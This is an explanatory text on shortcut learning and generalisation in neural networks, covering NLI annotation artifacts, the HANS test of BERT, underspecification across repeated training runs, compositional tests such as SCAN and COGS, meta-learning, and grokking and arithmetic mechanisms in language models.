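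Removing one shortcut can also make some errors more common. In Alavi's linear model, each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the right answer, and the model is right when the total is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bird counts for 1.5 and the background and a watermark count for 2 each. For a bird on the wrong background with a matching watermark, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 1.5 and the answer is right. Once the network no longer depends on the watermark, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the answer is wrong. The worst case, where the background and watermark are both misleading, still improves from −2.5 to −0.5.

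Bad edits are a greater danger. An edit that turns a gull into a sparrow but keeps the label "waterbird" trains the network to ignore the bird. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, Alavi found that one such mistake among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

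## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

Networks that process text learn shortcuts too, and a person can often state the faulty rule after reading a few examples. Much of the research uses *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each example has a *premise*, a *hypothesis* and one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, *contradiction* means that it must be false, and *neutral* means that it could be either. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

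Two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, were standard in the late 2010s. SNLI took its premises from photo captions and MultiNLI from ten genres of English. For both, paid online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

### Guessing the label without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI test examples and 53.9% of MultiNLI examples from the genres used in training, whereas always choosing the most common label would get about 35% right. It shouldn't be possible to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, since the same sentence can follow from one premise and contradict another.

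The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, many used words like "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For an entailment they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral sentence they added a purpose. SNLI's guidelines may have encouraged this. They included the example about the dogs, and "outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

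Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such networks rely heavily on the clues, but the gap alone doesn't establish this, because the easy examples may be easy for other reasons too. The 72.7% also suggests that the network often used the premise, since the classifier's clues pointed to the wrong label on every hard example.

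Deleting the easy examples from the training set can create new clues. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word becomes a sign that the label is entailment or neutral. Having language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers doesn't remove the clues, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict the labels of machine-written hypotheses without the premise.

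### The HANS test

A network that reads both sentences can still compare them badly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were using three faulty rules, each a special case of the one before:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap: accept any hypothesis made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
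| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These rules usually give the right label for the MultiNLI training examples they apply to. For instance, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A network could learn a second shortcut about negation to handle these and still keep the word-overlap rule.

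The researchers built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, because a network could otherwise have rejected "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

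The strongest network they tested was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers had *pre-trained* it to fill in missing words in a large body of text. McCoy and colleagues then *fine-tuned* it, which means that they trained it further on labelled examples, in this case from MultiNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. Its accuracy on HANS was:

| Rule tested | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
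|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The average is about 55%, little more than the 50% that a network would get by always answering "entailment". BERT misjudged every pair in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they didn't make the same errors as the models. The researchers excluded more than half of the online workers for failing simple control questions. The rest scored 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

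BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think that MultiNLI did too little to train it to use this information for inference. Similarly, the earlier layers of the Waterbirds networks held information about the bird that the last layer underused.

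### Adding such examples to the training set

The researchers next added 30,000 new examples, built from the HANS templates, to the 392,702 in MultiNLI. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its ordinary score didn't fall. But it might just have memorised which templates go with which label, so the researchers retrained it without some kinds of sentence and tested it on those.

| Kind of pair left out of the added examples | Correct answer | MultiNLI only | With the other HANS examples |
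|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Does not follow | 0% | 100% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | Does not follow | 8% | 84% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | Does not follow | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran" | Follows | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Follows | 100% | 0% |

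The first two rows show real transfer to new kinds of sentence. BERT also kept 96% accuracy on "certainly", where the hypothesis does follow, so it had not simply learned to reject every sentence that begins with an adverb. But it rejected nearly everything with "unless" and "because", so it seems to have learned to reject sentences with those words whether or not the hypothesis follows.

BERT failed most clearly on passive sentences. In that run, the only passives among the added examples were ones whose hypothesis did not follow, and BERT also rejected passives whose hypothesis did follow. In another run, the added passives were all ones whose hypothesis followed, and BERT accepted all the passives whose hypothesis did not. A network that had learned to identify who did what to whom could have classified both kinds correctly after training on either. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut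 that linked passives to one label.

A test by other researchers, which uses comparisons such as whether one animal is nastier than another, also gave a mixed result. HANS contains no such comparisons. The added examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs where the hypothesis did not follow, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. They therefore taught BERT something that applied outside the HANS templates, but much less than English grammar. What BERT learned depended on which contrasts the added examples included.

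### One hundred runs of the same training

The HANS scores for BERT came from a single fine-tuned network. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). Every run started from the same pre-trained parameters and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

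| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap, does not follow | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, subsequence, does not follow | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent, does not follow | 3% | 13% | 24% |

Depending on luck, someone who had trained only one of these networks could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it handles word order moderately well. They could not have told from the MultiNLI score that other networks trained the same way handled word order differently.

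McCoy and colleagues suggest that many parameter settings fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one, so small chance differences determine where training ends. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found that the runs with good and bad word-overlap scores lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Once gradient descent has settled in one basin, nothing pushes it towards the other.

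### Underspecification in other systems

The 100 runs are a clear case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, contrast this with cases like the coloured digits, where the rule with the best in-distribution score has to use the misleading feature. But a network that understood English syntax would score no worse on MultiNLI than one that didn't.

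Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters: the transmission rate β, and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. At first, when almost nobody is immune, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. With invented numbers, β = 0.8 and D = 2 give 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per day, and β = 0.4 and D = 10 give 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 as well, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

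1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is about 8% for the first pair and 40% for the second. Which pair gradient descent returns depends on the value of D from which it starts.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks by repeating the training with different random numbers. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet's unusual views the standard deviation was just 0.2 points, so the variation depends a lot on the shift. Ten networks that detect eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. Ten skin-disease networks differed across skin types, but chance could explain most of that.

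For language, the researchers also pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MultiNLI. Both stages affected the HANS score. The rank correlation between HANS and ordinary scores was only 0.07, where 0 means no relation, so picking the run with the best ordinary score would not have helped find one that did well on HANS. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, all the networks did about equally well, but some associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others did.

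Underspecification explains why the runs differ, but not why they did so badly on average. None of the 100 networks got more than 14% of the subsequence examples right when the hypothesis did not follow. Something all the runs shared, such as the MultiNLI examples or BERT's pre-training, must have favoured the faulty rules.

### Larger and more recent language models

These experiments are now dated. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and people usually prompt current language models with a question instead of fine-tuning them on MultiNLI. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a single dataset should be less likely to learn that dataset's quirks.

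Researchers still find shortcuts in fine-tuned models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI. Its new training method raised their HANS accuracy mainly on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so the comparison models still made errors on those pairs.

Large language models also learn shortcuts from their training text. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found two such shortcuts in three families of models. First, the models tended to accept a hypothesis that their training text was likely to contain, whatever the premise. In an invented example, the premise is "The Seine flows near a farm" and the hypothesis is "The Seine flows through Paris", which is true but doesn't follow. Second, the models used word frequency.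 Sprinting entails running, and general words like "run" are often more common than specific ones like "sprint", so frequency can indicate the direction of an entailment to a model that doesn't understand the words.

Word overlap still matters too. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to do worse on inferences from metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may be easier for other reasons. Relying on overlap can also still help on new data. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on the amount of overlap scored 57% on the unfiltered examples and 40% on the hardest filtered set, by a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

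None of these results shows how the strongest models of 2026 would do on HANS. A high score would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences may be in the models' training data. Newer tests cover more shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), for example, combines HANS with tests of negation words, irrelevant differences in position, and text in the style of the Bible.

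### What a constructed test can show

Counterexamples can refute the claim that a network follows the intended rule, but they are weaker evidence about which rule it follows instead. In every HANS pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, so a network that answered "entailment" whenever the sentences looked unfamiliar would get the same scores as one that used word overlap. Distinguishing the two networks requires changing the overlap while keeping the right answer the same. An earlier test that McCoy and colleagues cite did this by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and it also found signs of the overlap rule.

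We learn even less about the rule when a network passes, because a pass excludes only the shortcuts that the researcher thought of. HANS could not have revealed the tendency to accept familiar statements, since its sentences are about unnamed doctors and lawyers. Results on one test may also be a poor guide to results on another. Across the 100 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, the correlation between results on HANS and on each of eleven other tests of shortcuts and robustness was at most about 0.2, even for the tests of word overlap.

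Some researchers therefore want to find shortcuts without guessing them first. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that studying a network's internal workings could do this for NLI. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts in the data, followed by training that reduces BERT's reliance on them. Accuracy on the HANS word-overlap pairs where the hypothesis does not follow rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, though results varied widely across the three runs behind the second figure. Researchers had known about the overlap rule for years, so this is better evidence that the search can recover known shortcuts than that it can find unsuspected ones.

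## New combinations of known words

In the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, the two sentences use the same ordinary words and differ only in how they are arranged. *Compositional generalisation* means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. People were arguing about whether neural networks could do this thirty years before BERT.

### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn made the best-known case against networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind as a neural network. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

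1. Thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A mind that builds thoughts from reusable parts would explain this. If it has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a procedure that can put either person in either position, it can form both thoughts.
3. A network of weighted connections doesn't guarantee it. Someone could build a network with one unit that stands for "John loves Mary" and no unit for the reverse.
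4. Networks therefore explain systematicity only if they implement a system of symbols, and then the symbols do the explaining.

The first premise covers only abilities with the same structure. Someone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" should be able to make the same inference from any two statements joined by "and", but may still be unable to add two and three.

Connectionists can reply that a network might learn reusable parts because they help it fit its training data. The third premise allows for this, since it is only about what the design guarantees. Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A program whose rules allowed only John to be the one who loves would have symbols for both people but couldn't represent Mary's love for John.

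Early experiments on whether ordinary training produces such parts were inconclusive. The 2018 paper *Jump to better conclusions* cites some in which small networks failed on new pairs of familiar items and others in which they behaved systematically. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained many networks that differed only in their random starting values, and a few of the networks learned to compose functions. As with the 100 runs of BERT, the training data did not determine which solution a network would find.

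### Translating commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a cleaner test called SCAN. A network receives a command in a tiny version of English and has to output the right sequence of actions. There are 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation. "Jump opposite left after walk around left", for example, works like this:

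1. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, so as to face backwards, and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
2. "Walk around left" means walking once after each of four left turns: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

A short program with one rule per word could translate every command. The rule for "twice", for instance, would be to translate whatever comes before it and write the result two times.

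Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading type of network for machine translation. They tried 180 designs, trained each five times, and held out different commands from training in each experiment. The table gives the best design's average accuracy in each.

| Commands held out for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
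| All longer commands that include "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands that include "jump" | 1.2% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |

In the second and third experiments, the network was trained on "turn left" or "jump" only as a command by itself, and on the other verbs in every kind of combination. In the fourth, no training command needed more than 22 actions. Generalising to longer action sequences is a separate difficulty. Even when the researchers gave the best network the number of actions to produce, its accuracy rose only to 60.2%.

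The 99.8% looks less impressive given how SCAN's commands are built. Only 102 commands lack "and" or "after", and every other command joins two of those, which gives 102 × 102 × 2 + 102 = 20,910 commands in total. A network could therefore learn the 102 short commands whole, learn to join them, and pass the random test without learning what "twice" means. Lake and Baroni checked for this overlap and found that even when they trained on only 2% of the commands, every short command in the test set, alone or as half of a longer one, also occurred in the training set, eight times on average. The network still had to learn to join them, but it reached about 93% accuracy with only 4% of the commands, or about 840 examples.

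The network did much better with "turn left" than with "jump" because training often required it to produce LTURN, which "walk left" also needs, but required JUMP only for the single command "jump". Still, in a typical run, all 45 errors in the "turn left" test were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong, which is hard to imagine in a person who knew what the words meant.

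The same thing happened in translation from English to French. Lake and Baroni invented the adjective "daxy" and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" to a small training set. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple sentences such as "you are daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced by "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

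### What a held-out combination tests

The training commands are equally consistent with a language in which "jump" works like "walk", so that "jump twice" means two jumps, and one in which "jump" is an exception. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) accordingly attributes the failure to real biases in the training set. Natural languages have such exceptions. For example, "tired" and "asleep" both fit into "the man is…", but English speakers say "the tired man" and not "the asleep man".

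A held-out combination therefore tests whether a learner's inductive bias leads it to treat the new word like the old ones. Most people would treat "jump" like "walk", but the network did not. Lake and Baroni could see this by comparing the lists of numbers it computed internally for different commands, using a similarity measure on which 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), while the nearest command to "jump" scored only 0.15.

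Lake and Baroni acknowledged that "jump" by itself might be too little evidence, so they added a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 such additions, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had rules for "twice" and "around" should have needed far fewer examples. The gradual improvement suggests that the network extended its patterns piece by piece, much as BERT had learned from added HANS sentences.

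Other splits of SCAN use no new words. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held out phrases such as "jump around right", although the networks had seen "jump", "around" and "right" in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but the conclusion was still that the networks had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors followed no clear rule. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* reports a substantial improvement from a design that processes word order and word meaning separately. That design has part of the answer built in, as the convolutional network did for the moved stars and moons.

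### COGS and the choice of test

COGS, which Kim and Linzen released in 2020, uses more natural sentences. The network translates each sentence into a logical form that lists who did what. For "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the form records that there is a balloon, that it was drawn, and that Emma drew it. Of the 21 kinds of test in COGS, 18 use familiar sentence structures with words in new roles, and 3 use new and more complex structures.

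Scores on such tests depend partly on training details unrelated to composition, such as how long training lasts. In a later comparison, an ordinary transformer reached about 94% on the 18 word-based tests after 300 passes through the data, slightly more passes than in the already extended training that earlier researchers had recommended for a strong baseline. A low score from a briefly trained network is therefore weak evidence about that type of network as a whole.

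How well networks appear to handle new combinations of known words depends heavily on the choice of test. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) compares a COGS task on which models generally succeed with one on which no current model makes any progress. It argues that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks, so a single average over all 21 COGS tasks would hide what the networks can and can't do.

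### Training on many small languages

Training might supply the right inductive bias when a network lacks it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, developed a method called *meta-learning for compositionality*, in which each training episode has its own small grammar. The network receives some worked examples in that episode's language and a new instruction to translate. A word may mean red in one episode and "repeat three times" in another, so memorising its meaning doesn't help. To do well over many episodes, the network has to learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.

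One of these languages served as the final test, for people as well as networks. The outputs are coloured circles:

| Instruction | Output | What the new word does |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | |
| wif | green | |
| lug | blue | |
| dax fep | red red red | "fep" repeats three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "blicket" alternates |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "kiki" swaps the two sides |

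"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" combines two of the rules. The part before "kiki" gives green red green, the part after it gives blue, and swapping them gives blue green red green.

Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, none of which used the test grammar. With its parameters then fixed, the network received 14 examples in the test language and had to translate 10 new instructions. Twenty-five people answered correctly 80.7% of the time on the same task. The network scored 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers from its output probabilities. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

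The near-match with people is partly by design. For a fifth of the training instructions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the output of a procedure that imitates human errors, and they chose that share to fit the human score. The same network got every answer right when it always gave its most probable one, which is better evidence of systematicity, although this was the best of ten runs. Some critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn have said that human thought is less rule-like than the two supposed, and people in the study often made the error of translating each word into a single circle, as if "fep" were just another colour.

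For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created the changing languages by shuffling word meanings within the existing training set.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands with "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS, 18 word-based tests | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The shuffling supplies the information that the original commands lacked. In some training episodes, "walk twice" can become "jump twice", with "jump" standing for whichever action that episode assigns to it. By choosing which words to shuffle, the researchers in effect showed the network that "jump" and "walk" are interchangeable.

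Meta-learning did not help with SCAN's longer action sequences or the three COGS tests with new sentence structures, and the network scored 0% on all of them. With the coloured circles, however, it answered correctly 77.8% of the time when the instruction and output were both longer than any in the examples. According to Lake and Baroni, the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its instruction is unlike the examples that come with it. The language in the circles test was new, but of the same kind as the 100,000 used in training. Shuffling the words of SCAN, by contrast, never makes a command longer, so the network had no practice in going beyond the lengths it had seen.

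How far this result answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on how one reads their challenge. It refutes the claim that a standard network can't be systematic without added symbolic machinery. But the same transformer scored 0.7% or 99.8% on "jump" depending on its training, so the design alone doesn't guarantee systematicity, which is their third premise. Connectionists never needed that guarantee for their reply, but they do need to explain how people acquire the skill, and Lake and Baroni accept that children don't practise on thousands of artificial grammars.

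Later work has extended the method beyond words. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes a meta-trained network that handled new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed. Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional-ARC*, applied meta-learning to spatial puzzles. Their network had only 5.7 million parameters but clearly outperformed the general-purpose language models GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The small network had specialised training for this type of puzzle, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of such practice than of the limits of large models.

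### Scale and coverage

Larger training sets might make special methods unnecessary. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of translating questions into database queries, found that more data kept helping but compositional generalisation remained difficult at every training size. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) were more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, which used artificial tasks whose parts they could control completely.

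Each task is a weighted sum of a few *modules*, which are tables of numbers. The sum is used to turn an input x into an output. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, without counting different weights. An ordinary fully connected network receives x and a description of the task. It trains on some combinations and then has to compute the outputs for others.

With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the outputs for held-out combinations were almost exactly right. This is a little surprising, because a larger network also has more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the combinations arbitrarily closely with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising them would require exponentially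 more. They prove only that this compact solution exists, but their experiments suggest that gradient descent often finds it.

The network's performance depended on which combinations were in the training data as well as how many. The network could not learn a module that never appeared in training, and accuracy fell noticeably if a module appeared only rarely. Having a few very common modules did no harm. The network also failed when the modules fell into groups that never appeared together, even though every module was in the training data.

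An invented example shows why. Module A passes x to a unit, and module B passes −x to a unit. Each unit outputs the sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative, and the final output is the sum over all units. For x = 3, A alone gives 3 and B alone gives 0. If both modules feed the same unit, together they give 3 − 3 = 0, but if they feed different units, they give 3 + 0 = 3. Training on A alone and B alone can't determine which arrangement is right, whatever values of x are included. As with the two hospital worlds, more data of the same kind would not help, but a few examples of A and B together would.

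Experiments with images also suggest that coverage matters. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations shown. Generalisation to new combinations improved with the diversity of the data rather than its amount alone. They also prove that a network can generalise perfectly from a few combinations if it represents each combination as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. CLIP and DINO, another pre-trained image network, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that their representations only partly have this structure.

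Nobody knows exactly which modules underlie ordinary photographs or prose, so it is hard to tell whether a large real data set covers them well enough. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge this and cite several studies in which larger models still did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

### Correct outputs without the expected parts

A high score on new combinations doesn't show how a network produced it. Redhardt and colleagues examined their networks with a *probe*, here a weighted sum used to recover the task's modules from a network's internal activity. The better a network generalised, the better the probe worked. In networks that generalised badly, the deeper layers had lost the information about the modules, even when the input had specified them explicitly. In image generators, too, success with prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt" correlated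 with how well a probe could recover the separate concepts.

Another experiment from 2025 found networks that scored well without learning reusable parts. It used two tasks with small coloured pictures, in the style of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The network is given a picture and a one-bit instruction, and has to draw the picture after an object has moved or, in the other task, rotated. Every network was perfect on in-distribution tests, but the standard designs failed on new combinations. When a convolutional network made an error on the easier movement test, it almost always drew the right object in the wrong place. It had apparently learned each kind of object together with the movements that object made in training.

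The researchers also designed a network that builds its output by copying pixels from the input in whole rows and columns. It was almost perfect on new combinations in the movement task but failed in the rotation task. Its last layer shows where each output pixel came from, and the pixels it copied together formed rows and columns rather than objects.

Copying rows and columns shifts a picture correctly, so the network had learned something that holds beyond its training examples. But the rule came largely from the network's design, and the network had no representation of an object that it could also use for rotation. The movement test could not reveal this, because a network that represented objects would have passed it too. The researchers needed a second task and an inspection of the copied pixels to distinguish the two kinds of network. They tested only a few small networks with little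 tuning, so their results show that a high score can mislead in this way, but not how often.

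## Arithmetic and sliding puzzles

Arithmetic has exact rules, so researchers can compare the steps inside a network with a method they know is correct. In one case they found a complete method that nobody had programmed into the network.

### Filling in a table

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 gives 3. All the sums modulo a given number fit into a finite table. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some entries of such tables and tested them on the rest. They tried addition, division and other operations, mostly modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 follows 4, so a network could learn about the numbers only from how they combined.

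In one run, a network trained on half of the division table got almost all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent, but showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. Someone who had stopped after 10,000 steps would have seen an ordinary case of overfitting. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

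The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough, and with more data the two accuracies rose more closely together. For one operation, when the networks trained on about a quarter of the table, removing 1% of the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some tables the networks did not generalise at all. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training entries, even when those made up 95% of the table.

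### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It memorised these quickly and answered nearly all the others correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

The network treats addition modulo 113 as rotation around a circle. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, which wraps around to 17.

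1. Place the numbers 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. This puts 100 at A = 318.6° and 30 at B = 95.6°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.750 and −0.662 for 100, and −0.097 and 0.995 for 30.
2. Combine the two angles with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B. This gives 0.750 × (−0.097) − (−0.662) × 0.995 = 0.586. A similar identity gives a sine of about 0.81. These values belong to an angle of 54.2°, which is the position of 17. The angles add up to 414.2°, but a full turn makes no difference to a sine or cosine, so the network gets the remainder without a separate division.
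3. Give each possible answer c, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for 17 and lower for every other number.

On this circle, 16 and 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 17. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, on which neighbouring numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart, and added the scores. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. The scores for 16 and 18 fall to about −2.

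The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Its predictions got clearly worse when they removed any one of the five circles from its output, but improved when they removed everything else, cutting the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network used the method and didn't just contain numbers that resembled it.

Knowing the method also let the researchers track how it developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on those sums depended increasingly on the five circles, although its loss on unseen sums stayed high. That loss then dropped suddenly as the memorised answers disappeared. A test on unseen sums at pass 9,000 would therefore not have revealed that the network had already largely learned the rule.

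Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table, so the penalty favours it once both give the right answers. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay. The penalty helps only if the intended rule needs smaller parameters than the alternatives. In Waterbirds, a strong penalty of this kind had made ordinary training worse for the rarest group.

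The delay isn't specific to arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They trace it to a difference in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters.

The rotation method is a general rule, but only within one closed table of sums. Nanda and colleagues drew the unseen sums at random from the same table as the training sums, so this is an in-distribution test. Each of the 113 numbers appeared in dozens of training sums. The network has no symbol for 114 and no way of reading digits, so its success doesn't show whether a network can add numbers longer than those it has seen. A perfect score on the table also doesn't show which method a network has learned. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition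 either by this "clock" method or by a different one called "pizza".

### Many partial rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from the same text as everything else they learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer short problems like "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on two different problems, copied one component's activity from the second run into the first, and measured how much the answer changed. If the answer changes, that component matters for the calculation.

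In the smaller Llama model, a few components carried the numbers to the last position, and the middle and later layers then built up the answer there. In each of those layers, 1.5% of the units (about 200) were enough to achieve most of the model's performance. Many of these units followed a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the numbers, such as being even.

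An invented example shows how such patterns can produce an exact answer. One unit supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers from 140 to 160, and a third supports answers that end in 8. Together they pick out 158, the only answer all three support, although none of them has carried out the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". In a model whose training history was public, it developed gradually, and they found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method.

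This suggests that memorisation and rule-following may not be the only two options. The heuristics cover many more problems than the model could have seen, so it isn't just recalling answers. But it doesn't seem to be following a general rule either, since a unit that supports results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the result is 15,000.

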